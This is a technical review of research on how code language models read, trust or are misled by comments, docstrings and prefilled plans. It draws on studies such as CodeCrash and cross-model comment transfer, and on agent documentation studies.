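Two tasks that are equally hard for a programmer can differ in difficulty for a model. One alteration replaced the formula for decagonal numbers, 4n² − 3n, with the one for dodecagonal numbers, 5n² − 4n. GPT-5 rated the two tasks as equally hard, and they are for a programmer with a reference book. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed the original task and failed the new one, but it may have failed because it couldn't recall the new formula, not because it misread the specification. The same model also failed when "the k largest numbers" became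 "the k smallest", where lack of knowledge is a much less likely cause.

When a model fails the changed task, the best way to find out why is to look at the program it wrote. If the new task is just harder, the model's wrong programs should vary, but a model that falls back on memory should keep writing the program that passes the old tests. As with a misleading function name, the tester can also point out the change in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it was already able to write the new program.

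Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, although they designed it as an ability check for a study of something else. They wrote 20 pairs of rules, with both rules in each pair fitting the same vague description. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the original order (rule A) or sorting the result (rule B). Given only the vague description, all five models usually chose rule A. The researchers then stated one of the rules in the text and tested each resulting program on 30 new inputs for which the two rules give different answers.

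| Model | Chose B when the text was vague | Correct when the text stated A | Correct when the text stated B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8% | 68.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.0% | 84.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.8% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.7% | 100% | 100% |

The two largest models followed rule B, the less usual one, every time across 120 cases and three runs. Their habits clearly favoured rule A, so the text must have led them to follow rule B. The smaller models did 11 to 26 points worse on rule B, which could reflect habit, difficulty or both. Testers have to alter harder tasks for models that no longer fail on ones this short.

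## Supplying comments before the model writes code

A tester can also leave the prompt unchanged and write the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own answer so far. If the tester starts the answer with a comment, the model continues as though it had written the comment itself. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues used prefilling to find out which properties of a comment affect the code after it.

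They distinguish a comment's content from its form. The content is what it claims about the solution, such as which algorithm to use. The form is everything else, including length, layout, wording and tone. "Sort the list in ascending order" and "Sort the list in descending order" have almost the same form but opposite content.

### Stronger models write, weaker models continue

Pan and colleagues used three stronger models as sources of comments: Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7. Each source wrote a program for each of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems, starting with 5 to 15 lines of comments about the approach, edge cases and running time. Pan and colleagues discarded the code and put the comments at the start of answers by four weaker models, the recipients: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B. All four are small open models of roughly 8 or 9 billion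 parameters. Each recipient also had the full problem statement and gave one answer per problem at temperature 0.

In the baseline, the recipients had the same instruction to begin with a comment block but received no outside comments, so they wrote their own. The results therefore compare a stronger model's comments with the recipient's own, not with having no comments.

In one problem, the task is to count the different strings a person could have meant to type if they may have held down one key for too long. For "aabbb" the answer is 4 ("aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" and "aab"). In its baseline answer, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of repeated letters, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. Gemini's comments contained the correct formula, which is to subtract 1 from each group's length, add up the results and add 1, giving 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With these comments, Qwen3-8B used this formula and passed.

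### Correct, irrelevant and random comments

The table gives the average change in pass@1 over the 12 pairs of source and recipient. The paper prints these figures with percent signs, but they are percentage points. The average for failed solutions is calculated from the individual results.

| Comment block | Average change | Significant results out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| From a source's correct solution | +17.2 | 12 |
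| The same, with its lines shuffled | +11.7 | 10 |
| From a source's failed solution | +0.1 | 0 |
| Written for a different problem | −20.8 | 12 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 | 12 |

Correct comments raised every pair's score by 8 to 26 points. On 89 problems, at least three of the four recipient models went from failing to solving the problem when given Grok's comments, and none went from solving to failing. The reverse happened on only three problems.

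The form of the comments can't explain the gain, because comments for a different problem had about the same length and layout but lowered performance by 20.8 points. Random text did nearly as much harm, so most of that loss could come from having any useless text at the start of the answer rather than from recipients following the wrong comments.

Coherent but irrelevant comments lowered the pass rate by about three percentage points more than random text did. Out of 10,076 paired answers, 946 passed only with the random text and 650 passed only with the irrelevant comments. This suggests that the models sometimes followed comments about the wrong problem. Running their failed programs on the other problem's tests would show how often this happened.

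Shuffling the lines of a correct comment preserved about two-thirds of the gain. Pan and colleagues conclude that the lines work mostly as separate hints, such as the name of an algorithm or a reminder about an edge case, and only partly as a sequence of steps.

### One wrong step

In the one-error test, their tightest control, Pan and colleagues had Gemini edit each of its own correct comments to describe a solution that would fail, while keeping the comment's form. Gemini either replaced the main algorithm or reversed one key step or condition. In the typing problem, a comparable edit would turn the sum into a product. The table covers the 757 problems that Gemini had solved.

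| Recipient | No outside comment | Correct comment | One step made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

Qwen3-8B solved about 406 of these problems with no outside comment, 536 with the correct comment and 365 with the faulty one, which contained a single wrong step. The correct comment therefore raised the total by 130, while the faulty one lowered it by 41. The problems, the model receiving the comment and the comment's form stayed the same, so the changed content best explains the drop.

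All four recipients did significantly worse with the faulty comment than with the correct one, by 11 to 24 points, so they were clearly using the content. Only Qwen3-8B scored significantly below its baseline, which makes it the clearest evidence that a wrong step misled a model. The other three scored roughly at their baselines. They may have rejected some of the faulty comments and solved those problems unaided, or they may have followed the wrong step on some problems while the remaining correct lines helped on others. Checking their programs for the wrong step would distinguish these explanations.

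Comments from failed solutions are much weaker evidence, because the recipients' baselines on those problems were only 1.4% to 10.8%, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could have made wrong.

A program can also fail when its comment is correct, so a failure doesn't show that the comment was wrong. In *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026), an expert checked 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote before coding. Ten of the resulting programs failed, and three of them came from correct explanations. The one-error test avoids this problem by making a comment wrong on purpose.

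The location of the error may matter too. In tests on mathematics, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters still got at least 95% of answers right when the reasoning was corrupted, as long as the line stating the answer was correct. A comment block can contain a similar line, like the formula in the typing problem. Anyone who repeats the one-error test should record whether the edit changed that line or an earlier step.

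### The same solution in a different style

Pan and colleagues also changed the form of correct comments while trying to keep the solution the same. The table gives the change in pass@1 compared with the unedited comments.

| Rewrite | What changed | Qwen3-8B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | Vocabulary and sentence structure | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Compressed | Length, cut to about half | −2.7 | +3.4 |
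| Hedged | Tone, with words such as "maybe" and "I think" | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Vague | Algorithm names and exact conditions replaced with general descriptions | −7.0 | −5.3 |

Paraphrasing hardly mattered, which fits the small average effects of light docstring rewording in *NLPerturbator*. Hedging made no significant difference either, so the recipients relied on tentative comments about as much as on confident ones. Seed-Coder-8B's gain from compressed comments is significant at the 0.05 level on its own but would not remain significant after a Holm correction for the table's eight comparisons.

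Only the vague versions, which were also the only ones that removed content, clearly hurt performance. Leaving out details still did these models far less harm than getting one wrong. Qwen3-8B lost 7 points with vague comments and almost 23 with a wrong step.

### Java and C#

Competitive programming in Python is a narrow setting, so Pan and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on RepoClassBench, where a model writes a complete class for an existing project. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the comments for 130 Java tasks and 61 C# tasks. The table shows the four recipients' combined flips where the paper reports them.

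| Comments | Language | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Java | 41 | 16 |
| For a different task | Java | 18 | 65 |
| For a different task | C# | 4 | 16 |

When given correct comments in C#, Seed-Coder-8B and Gemma each gained a net four of the 26 tasks that Claude had solved, and the other two models given them gained none.

The results point in the same direction as those in Python, but the evidence is weaker. Among the results for individual recipients, only one is significant after correction, a loss of 13.8 points for Qwen3-8B in Java with irrelevant comments. The pooled tests also count each task up to four times, once per recipient, as if the results were independent. A task that is easy for one recipient is probably easy for the others, so the pooled p-values (0.001 for correct comments in Java) may be too small.

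### Comments that models write for themselves

If correct comments help so much, an obvious remedy is to ask the model to write better ones. Pan and colleagues gave 14 models nine instructions about comments. Some set the amount of commenting, from none to several lines before each block of code. Others were for comments explaining what the code did, why it did it, or both.

Among the four recipients, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly under any instruction, gaining 4.4 points when told to write detailed comments. Correct comments from the sources had raised its score by 18.1 points on average, so prompting recovered about 24% of that gain at best. The two figures cover different problems, because the 18.1 points come only from problems that the sources solved. On all problems, the sources' comments raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 15 points, which would put the share at 29%.

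The models generally followed the instructions, but writing more comments didn't reliably improve their code. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, gained 7.2 points when it explained both what the code did and why, but lost 13.7 when it had to put all its comments at the top. Writing a separate plan first and then coding from it didn't significantly help GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, even though Gemini's comments could improve other models' programs. This is likely because a model's plan mostly contains what it would have worked out anyway, including its mistakes.

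Hadhoud and colleagues found the same contrast with 19 models on 83 contest problems. Explanations by human experts raised the average score by 14.5 points, while the models' own explanations lowered it by 0.1.

Even so, some models seem to depend on their own comments. Comments normally make up more than half of Gemma's output, and its score fell 14.5 points when it was told to write none. Its programs contained roughly as much code as before, so shorter code is unlikely to be the cause. Across models, the amount of commenting is a poor guide to which ones are better. In a survey of 88 models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved about 81% of LiveCodeBench, although comments made up 0.1% of the first model's code and 71% of the second's.

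### Would larger models behave the same way?

The recipient models are small, and a stronger model might notice a wrong step and ignore it. No published study seems to have run the one-error test on a frontier code model, but several have tested parts of the question.

Larger models benefit from good plans in their prompts. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one model's plan in another model's prompt and tested the resulting programs on 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems.

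| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.6% | 26.3% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |

Plans could also lower scores. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% with a plan from the weaker Qwen3.5-27B. The plan may have contained errors, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost even more with its own plan, so having to follow any fixed plan may be part of the problem. Wang, Sun and colleagues also turned off the models' optional thinking modes. With thinking on, the models might have been better able to spot a bad plan.

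Frontier models can follow bad advice in other settings. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added one plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks that ask an AI agent to fix real software. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. However, the suggestions came from the user, and the agents may have deferred to a person where they wouldn't defer to a comment in their own answer.

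Two studies of reasoning models came closer to prefilling by inserting text into the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted the start of a solution to an unrelated question. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, recovered no better than smaller ones on tasks that included HumanEval, and often did worse.

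Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. When they inserted one arithmetic mistake into the reasoning on school maths problems, Qwen3-4B still got about 63% of the final answers right, down from 96% without the mistake. But a wrong sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 is much easier to catch than an unsuitable algorithm.

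### From solutions to requirements

The comments in these experiments describe how to solve a problem, whereas a docstring describes what the program must do. Turning "add up the group lengths" into code is easier than working out from the problem statement that a sum is needed. A model could therefore use solution comments well and still miss a requirement that appears only in the docstring.

The one-error test doesn't show that the recipients ignored the problem statement either. The statement was correct throughout, so in principle they could have used it to reject the wrong step. But they would have had to work out why the suggested algorithm fails, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

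A tester can adapt the method to requirements by moving one rule out of the docstring and into the supplied comment. The docstring for `count_long_words` would ask only for the number of long words, with no examples, and the answer would begin with one of these two lines:

```python
# A word is long if it has more than limit characters.
# A word is long if it has at least limit characters.
```

Neither line contradicts the docstring, so a model that uses the comment should write `>` after the first and `>=` after the second. The tester can put the same two sentences in the docstring and compare the results. If the model follows "at least" when it appears in its own answer but not when it appears in the docstring, it can turn the rule into correct code, and the failure lies in how it uses the docstring.

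## True and false comments beside existing code

When a model writes a new function, the description decides which program is correct. When the function already exists, the code decides what it does, and a comment can only describe it correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a model sees this finished function and has to give the result for "a small red boat" with a limit of 3:

```python
def count_long_words(text, limit):
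    # Count the words that have at least limit characters.
    return sum(len(w) > limit for w in text.split())
```

Python ignores the comment, so the answer is 2. A model that answers 3 has probably followed the comment, because "red" counts under "at least" but not under `>`. The comment may still describe what the programmer wanted better than the code does, in which case the code has a bug. But the question of what the code returns has only one right answer, while either choice could be reasonable when a docstring disagrees with a function's name.

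### How CodeCrash inserts false text

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind with 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 use short functions from CRUXEval, all written by a language model and named `f`. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode. In output prediction, a model sees a function and a call and has to give the result. In input prediction, which uses only the CRUXEval functions, it sees a function and a result and has to find a call that produces that result.

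The researchers first removed all comments from the code, then added false text in one of three forms.

| Form | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | Beside definitions, loops, conditions, assignments and similar elements | A note that a loop has no effect |
| False messages | In the same kinds of places, inside `print` statements | A message that the function always returns zero |
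| A wrong answer | In one comment, beside the definition or the `return` line | "The return value is 3" when it is 2 |

GPT-4o wrote the text, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. They also ran every altered program to make sure it still worked.

### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

Seventeen standard models from 2024 performed output prediction in two separate runs, answering directly in one and working through the code step by step first in the other. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with no comments, with false comments and with a wrong answer in a comment, in that order. The figures are calculated from the published baselines and drops in accuracy.

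| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.8 / 55.5 / 59.5% | 91.8 / 87.2 / 90.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4 / 66.1 / 53.9% | 86.0 / 81.5 / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 / 41.7 / 57.2% | 89.1 / 83.5 / 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 / 50.3 / 55.8% | 89.5 / 73.7 / 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 / 30.3 / 41.5% | 70.7 / 45.7 / 63.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4 / 44.0 / 46.3% | 77.6 / 66.5 / 73.0% |

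Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss caused by wrong answers from 11 points to 5, but reduced the loss caused by false comments only from 13 points to 11. The paper describes a larger improvement for false comments because it uses relative losses, which fell from 24% to 15%, but much of that drop comes from the higher starting accuracy of step-by-step answers. False `print` messages lowered accuracy about as much as false comments in direct answers (13 points) and more in step-by-step answers (15 points, compared with 11).

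Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly resisted false comments but often accepted a wrong answer, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite. A test using only one kind of false text would therefore not rank these models fairly.

Sampling noise can't explain losses of this size. Each model gave three direct answers to every prompt, and in 96% of cases all three were right or all three were wrong. A bigger weakness is that the baseline has no comments, so some of the loss could come from clutter. Adding useless code lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average. Testing true or irrelevant comments of the same length would have shown how much any added text lowers accuracy. Clutter is a poor explanation for the effect of comments that state a wrong answer, though, because each is a single short comment. On LiveCodeBench, such a comment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct accuracy from 73.8% to 41.8%.

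A model might have a sensible reason to defer to a programmer's notes, so Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. The instruction hardly helped when the models answered directly. False comments had lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on LiveCodeBench from 67.8% without comments to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it to only 41.8%. When the model reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its score on clean code. Because the models had been told to ignore the comments, deference can't explain the remaining errors.

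### A correct trace and a wrong conclusion

One of GPT-4o's failures shows how a comment can win even after a model has worked out the right answer. The function, without its comments, is:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    result = {}
    for d in (a, b, c):
        result.update(dict.fromkeys(d))
    return result
```

The function collects every item from three inputs as the keys of a dictionary, with `None` as each value. The paper prints the call with only two inputs, `(1,)` and `(1, 2)`, but adding a second `(1,)` would give the listed result. With that addition, the first `(1,)` produces `{1: None}`, the second changes nothing, and `(1, 2)` adds the key 2, so the function returns `{1: None, 2: None}`.

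The false comments included a claim that the update "has no effect on result's contents" and another that the function always returns an empty dictionary. GPT-4o traced the code correctly and arrived at the right dictionary, but then contradicted its trace by concluding that the updates had no effect.

GPT-4o never mentioned the comments in its reasoning, so a tester who searched the reasoning for references to them would wrongly conclude that they had no effect. In a similar case, Qwen2.5-72B referred to the false text. It tracked a dictionary correctly, then returned an empty list because a `print` message had described the function as returning one.

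In a third case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a function with and without a comment that gave the answer as 3. It followed the same intermediate steps to the correct result, 4, both times, but with the comment present it reported 3 as its final answer. The comment therefore seems to have affected only the conclusion. These are selected examples, so they show that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

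### Extra reasoning and QwQ-32B's collapse

The researchers also tested three models trained to reason before they answer, one of them at two levels of effort. The models' LiveCodeBench results follow, in the same order as before (no comments, false comments, wrong answer).

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 / 86.6 / 79.3% | 240 / 265 / 330 |
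| o3-mini, high effort | 100 / 94.4 / 71.6% | 1,084 / 2,136 / 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 / 97.1 / 99.2% | 906 / 1,512 / 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 / 94.4 / 97.9% | 1,518 / 1,669 / 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B rejected nearly all the wrong answers but used two to three times as many tokens. With high effort, o3-mini used more than three times its usual number of tokens and still lost 28 points, more than it lost with low effort. Part of that loss may come from unfinished answers, because the researchers capped o3-mini at 20,000 tokens and at least one answer reached the cap. Given the average length, at most about 14% of answers could have reached the cap if the others were no shorter than usual, which would account for half of the loss.

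QwQ-32B kept reasoning past 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. One of these questions used a function that looks for three numbers in a list, with the middle one larger than the other two, and returns their smallest possible sum. The list was 6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, which falls and then rises, so no such trio exists. The function therefore returns −1, but a comment gave the answer as 12.

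QwQ-32B calculated −1 and got −1 again when it checked. Its reasoning then mentioned the comment and expressed doubt about the result. It repeated the calculation several times, got −1 each time, and started to look for numbers that add up to 12. It found 3, 4 and 5 in the list and generated reasons why 12 should be right. Its output ended with "I'm confused" and more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm".

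Such collapses are rare, but the four runaway cases could account for most of QwQ-32B's loss, since it solved only five fewer LiveCodeBench questions when wrong answers were present. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer reasoning models may handle false comments better, although work from 2026 found that misleading names still caused reasoning models to make confident errors.

### Reading a comment and trusting it

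A model reads a comment if changing the comment changes its answer or its reasoning. It trusts the comment if it accepts the content without checking it against the code, or accepts it even though the code shows otherwise. For `count_long_words`, where the code uses `>`, three kinds of model would give these answers:

| Model | True comment ("more than") | False comment ("at least") |
|---|---|---|
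| Ignores comments | 2 | 2 |
| Reads comments and checks them | 2 | 2, perhaps with a warning or extra reasoning |
| Reads comments and trusts them | 2 | 3 |

The wrong answer 3 is evidence that the model read the comment, because a false comment would do no harm if models skipped comments as Python does. The losses in CodeCrash, like the harm from wrong comments supplied before generation, are therefore evidence against the claim that code models ignore comments. They don't show that a model will follow an exact requirement in a docstring, because accepting "the return value is 3" takes much less understanding than turning "at least" into `>=`.

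A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores comments and one that checks them both answer 2. When the code contained wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but its reasoning became almost three times as long, so it must have used the comments and then usually rejected them. Testers should record the length of the reasoning and any warnings as well as the score.

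Evaluators should also check whether a wrong answer is the one the comment implies, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that copied the comment's answer from one that lost its place in the code. In slides on the final version of the paper, Lam, Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between distraction, when false text disrupts the reasoning, and rationalisation, when a model tries to justify the text. QwQ-32B's search for numbers that add up to 12 is an example of rationalisation.

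### False comments that raise the score

False comments raised the average accuracy of direct answers on input prediction by 2.2 points, and 14 of the 17 standard models improved. Qwen2.5-7B went from 38.8% to 44.5%. But false comments lowered its score on output prediction with the same 800 functions from 43.3% to 18.2%, so its gain on input prediction probably does not reflect a better understanding of the code.

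One of GPT-4o's answers suggests an explanation. The function changes a text according to a string of rules. The rule `@` reverses the text, `~` puts it in capitals, and any other character is removed from the end of the text if it is there. The model had to find inputs that produce `HI~`. Without comments, GPT-4o chose the text `hi~` and the rules `~@`, which produce `~IH`. With false comments, it noted that most operations supposedly had no effect, and chose rules that would leave the text unchanged, so that it could supply `HI~` as the text and get `HI~` back.

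That answer is correct, but GPT-4o reached it by avoiding the part of the function it had gotten wrong. Input prediction allows this because many inputs can produce the same result. A comment that the operations do nothing is false in general but true for some inputs, and it can lead a model to those inputs. The gain shrank to 0.3 points when models reasoned step by step. But comments that gave a specific wrong input lowered accuracy by 12.6 points when models answered directly.

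A tester can make the task a better test of understanding by fixing some of the inputs. If the rules must be `~@`, the model has to work backwards through both operations to find a text such as `~ih`.

### Wrong and missing documentation in unit tests

Writing a unit test also requires a model to predict what code does, because the test pairs an input with the expected output. In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write tests for HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. They varied the documentation and ran each test on the unchanged code.

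| Documentation | GPT-3.5: tests written / passed | GPT-4: tests written / passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,323 / 44.7% | 3,832 / 78.5% |
| A comment or docstring from another function | 892 / 22.1% | 2,324 / 68.1% |

The incorrect documentation halved GPT-3.5's pass rate and lowered GPT-4's by about 10 points. Both models also wrote fewer tests, so GPT-4's passing tests fell from about 3,000 to about 1,600, a much larger loss than the drop in its pass rate alone would cause.

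Correct comments and docstrings, by contrast, made no significant difference to the pass rate, and neither did replacing all the names with random strings. Of these tests, only the one with wrong documentation showed that the models paid attention to the English in the code. True comments probably added little because they repeated what the code already showed. When Eghbali and colleagues hid the function's body, good docstrings clearly helped a model predict outputs.

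The models' tests did run a smaller share of the lines in each function when the documentation was missing, a difference the pass rate doesn't capture. The correct comments may have helped the models write more varied tests. Deleting only part of each docstring had small effects with no clear pattern.

Unit tests measure over-trust less cleanly than output prediction does, because they are meant to check what a function *should* do. If the docstring is right and the code is wrong, a good test fails. Macke and Doyle used code known to be correct, so a failed test in their study was a mistake, but writing tests from a docstring is often useful. Running the failed tests on the function that the docstring came from would show how many of them described that function.

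### True comments that help or harm a translation

Translating a program into another language is a third task in which the existing code determines what is correct. Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, had three models add comments to 1,100 programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Five models then translated the programs from each language into the other four, with and without the comments. A translation counted as successful if it ran and passed all the tests.

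Changes in the number of successes ranged from a fall of about 90% to a rise of 435%, but these extremes come from very low baselines. The 435% rise was from 20 to 107 successful programs out of 200. Two of the paper's detailed cases are more informative. The table's last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Translator and languages | Comments by | Successes out of 250, without / with comments | Newly successful | Newly failed |
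|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Python to Java | GPT-4o-mini | 129 / 224 | 103 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Python to Java | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 129 / 113 | 16 | 32 |
| CodeLlama-13B, Python to Go | GPT-4o-mini | 46 / 20 | 8 | 34 |
| CodeLlama-13B, Python to Go | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 46 / 41 | 17 | 22 |

GPT-4o-mini's comments greatly helped one translator and harmed another, so the benefit depends on the model that reads the comments as well as the one that writes them. Even in the worst of these cases, the comments fixed some programs.

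In one case where comments helped, a Python program prints the position of the only odd number in a list, or of the first even number if there isn't exactly one odd number. Granite-8B's Java version saved the position of the first odd number and used 0 to mean that it had found none. Java counts positions from 0, so the program went wrong when the first number was odd. For 1, 2, 2 it printed 2 instead of 1. When Granite was given GPT-4o-mini's comments, which explained that the program checks for exactly one odd number, it counted the odd numbers and passed. It also passed when Gupta and colleagues kept only the three comments that explained this logic.

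True comments can harm a translation. A Java program printed a rectangle of zeros and ones directly, one character at a time, and GPT-4o-mini's comments called the rectangle a "grid". CodeLlama translated the program correctly without the comments. With them, it created a variable called `grid` with room for 100 rows and 100 columns, filled it in and then printed it, so the translation failed on larger rectangles. The researchers attribute the failure to the word "grid", which may have suggested a design that the original code didn't use. This explanation is plausible, but they could have tested it by replacing "grid" with "output".

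Comments by human programmers helped less than short ones by models. On 200 Java programs, the human comments raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's successes by 6%, compared with 19% for either set of model-written comments. The researchers suggest that warnings and details about inputs distract the translator from what the code does. But the human comments were also about 19 words each, compared with 5 for the models' comments, so length could be part of the reason.

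Comments can break a translation that would otherwise work, so Gupta and colleagues propose adding them only after a plain translation fails its tests. One round of added comments raised the number of successes by 6% to 51% on average, depending on the models, and two rounds raised it by 23% to 71%. The method keeps every passing translation, so the total can't fall, and any retry might fix a failed one even without helpful comments. A tester could measure how much of the gain comes from the comments by retrying the failed programs with irrelevant comments or a reworded instruction.

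## Running the test on agents in whole repositories

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to open files, run commands and edit code, and seeing the results. In the earlier tests, the tester put the docstring in the prompt, so the model always received it. An agent usually receives only a task, such as a bug report, and has to find the relevant code itself in a repository (a project's full set of files). It may never open the file that contains the docstring. If it does, it can run the function to check whether the docstring is true.

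Failures are harder to explain when an agent works in a whole repository. Suppose a docstring specifies words with "at least" `limit` characters, but the agent implements "more than". The agent may not have opened the file, it may have seen the docstring without using it, or it may have noticed that the docstring conflicted with other code and trusted the code. A tester therefore has to record whether the agent opened the file, used the docstring in its edit, and noticed any conflict.

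### How much documentation agents see

Agents often finish a task after opening very few files. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) logged agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. GPT-5 opened only one file for 53.8% of the issues it resolved and at most three for 88.0%, so it would usually not have read a requirement in a fourth file.

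Opening more files doesn't guarantee success either. Li and colleagues routed imports through chains of files, added decoys near the right file and moved constants elsewhere, all without changing the projects' behaviour. Eight models then opened almost three times as many files on average, but the share of issues they resolved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied 557 real coding sessions. Only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a documentation file, and 43% of the sessions had none. Of the documentation events, 60.5% involved instruction files for agents or the agents' own notes, and 1.3% involved API references, which describe how to call a project's code. After a failure, agents read code first in 31.0% of cases and documentation first in 5.4%.

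These figures exclude docstrings, which an agent sees whenever it opens the surrounding code, so agents may see docstrings more often than separate documentation. Gao and Chen also recorded no agent explicitly checking code against documentation, but an agent can compare the two in its reasoning without making a tool call.

Many functions have little text for an agent to read. In the 20 popular Python projects behind *ReCUBE*, 54.4% of functions have no docstring, and only 18.1% have one that covers inputs and return values. The projects are recent and mostly related to AI, so older software may differ. The paper also gives almost the same percentages for files elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the figures count functions or files.

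When a docstring is missing, the code that calls the function can show what the function should do. On moderately hard *ReCUBE* tasks, agents that viewed more of the calling files tended to pass more tests (a correlation of about 0.4 for both models tested), but this correlation did not appear across all tasks. A tester who changes a docstring therefore has to check whether the callers contain the same information.

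### Removing documentation or evening it out

No published study seems to have changed the meaning of a docstring or comment in a repository and then checked whether an agent's edit followed the change. The closest experiments remove documentation, add it, or make it more uniform.

In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about ten Python projects. In one condition, they deleted every docstring, comment and documentation file. In another, the models could not access the project and had to answer from memory. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 1.

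| Questions | From memory | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 based on the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Documentation raised the score by 0.071 on the questions designed to need it and made almost no difference on the others. The agents were clearly using some of the text. But Zhang and colleagues told them to search the documentation first when it was available, so the gain includes the effect of that advice. Because the researchers deleted manuals and docstrings together, the docstrings' share of the gain is unknown. Answering a question is also easier than turning a requirement into a correct edit.

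In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) developed a way to write descriptions complete enough for a model to rebuild code that passed the original tests. Agents given the source code and a real issue to fix did no better when they also received these descriptions. A positive control showed that the test could detect an improvement. The descriptions probably repeated what the agents could learn from the code, which is also the likely reason true comments made little difference in single functions.

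The most detailed evidence on comments comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, May 2026), which built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave the same, but the cleaner one has fewer warnings from SonarQube, a code checker made by the researchers' employer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version, or 660 runs in total.

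The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3%) as on messy code (92.1%), but on clean code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Comments could have caused some of this difference, because the clean version of one project had 8,205 more comment lines than the messy one. Trivedi and Schmitt therefore evened out the comments in four pairs. They deleted redundant comments from the version with more, restored docstrings that were missing from one version of a matching function, and removed markers such as `TODO` from both. They then repeated the tasks with five runs per version. In the table, a negative percentage means the agent used fewer input tokens on the clean version.

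| Project | Extra comment lines in the clean version, before / after | Difference in input tokens, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-caas-poc | 8,205 / 223 | +1.2 / −18.0% |
| sonar-sca | 1,281 / −558 | +1.3 / −8.5% |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | −258 / −292 | −29.0 / −30.6% |
| genie | 54 / 56 | +5.2 / +3.0% |

In the first two projects, clean code saved tokens only after the researchers evened out the comments, so a difference in comments can't explain the saving. Part of the change in sonar-caas-poc came from shorter files. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the files the agent read, the difference in token use still moved from +2.9% to −13.0%.

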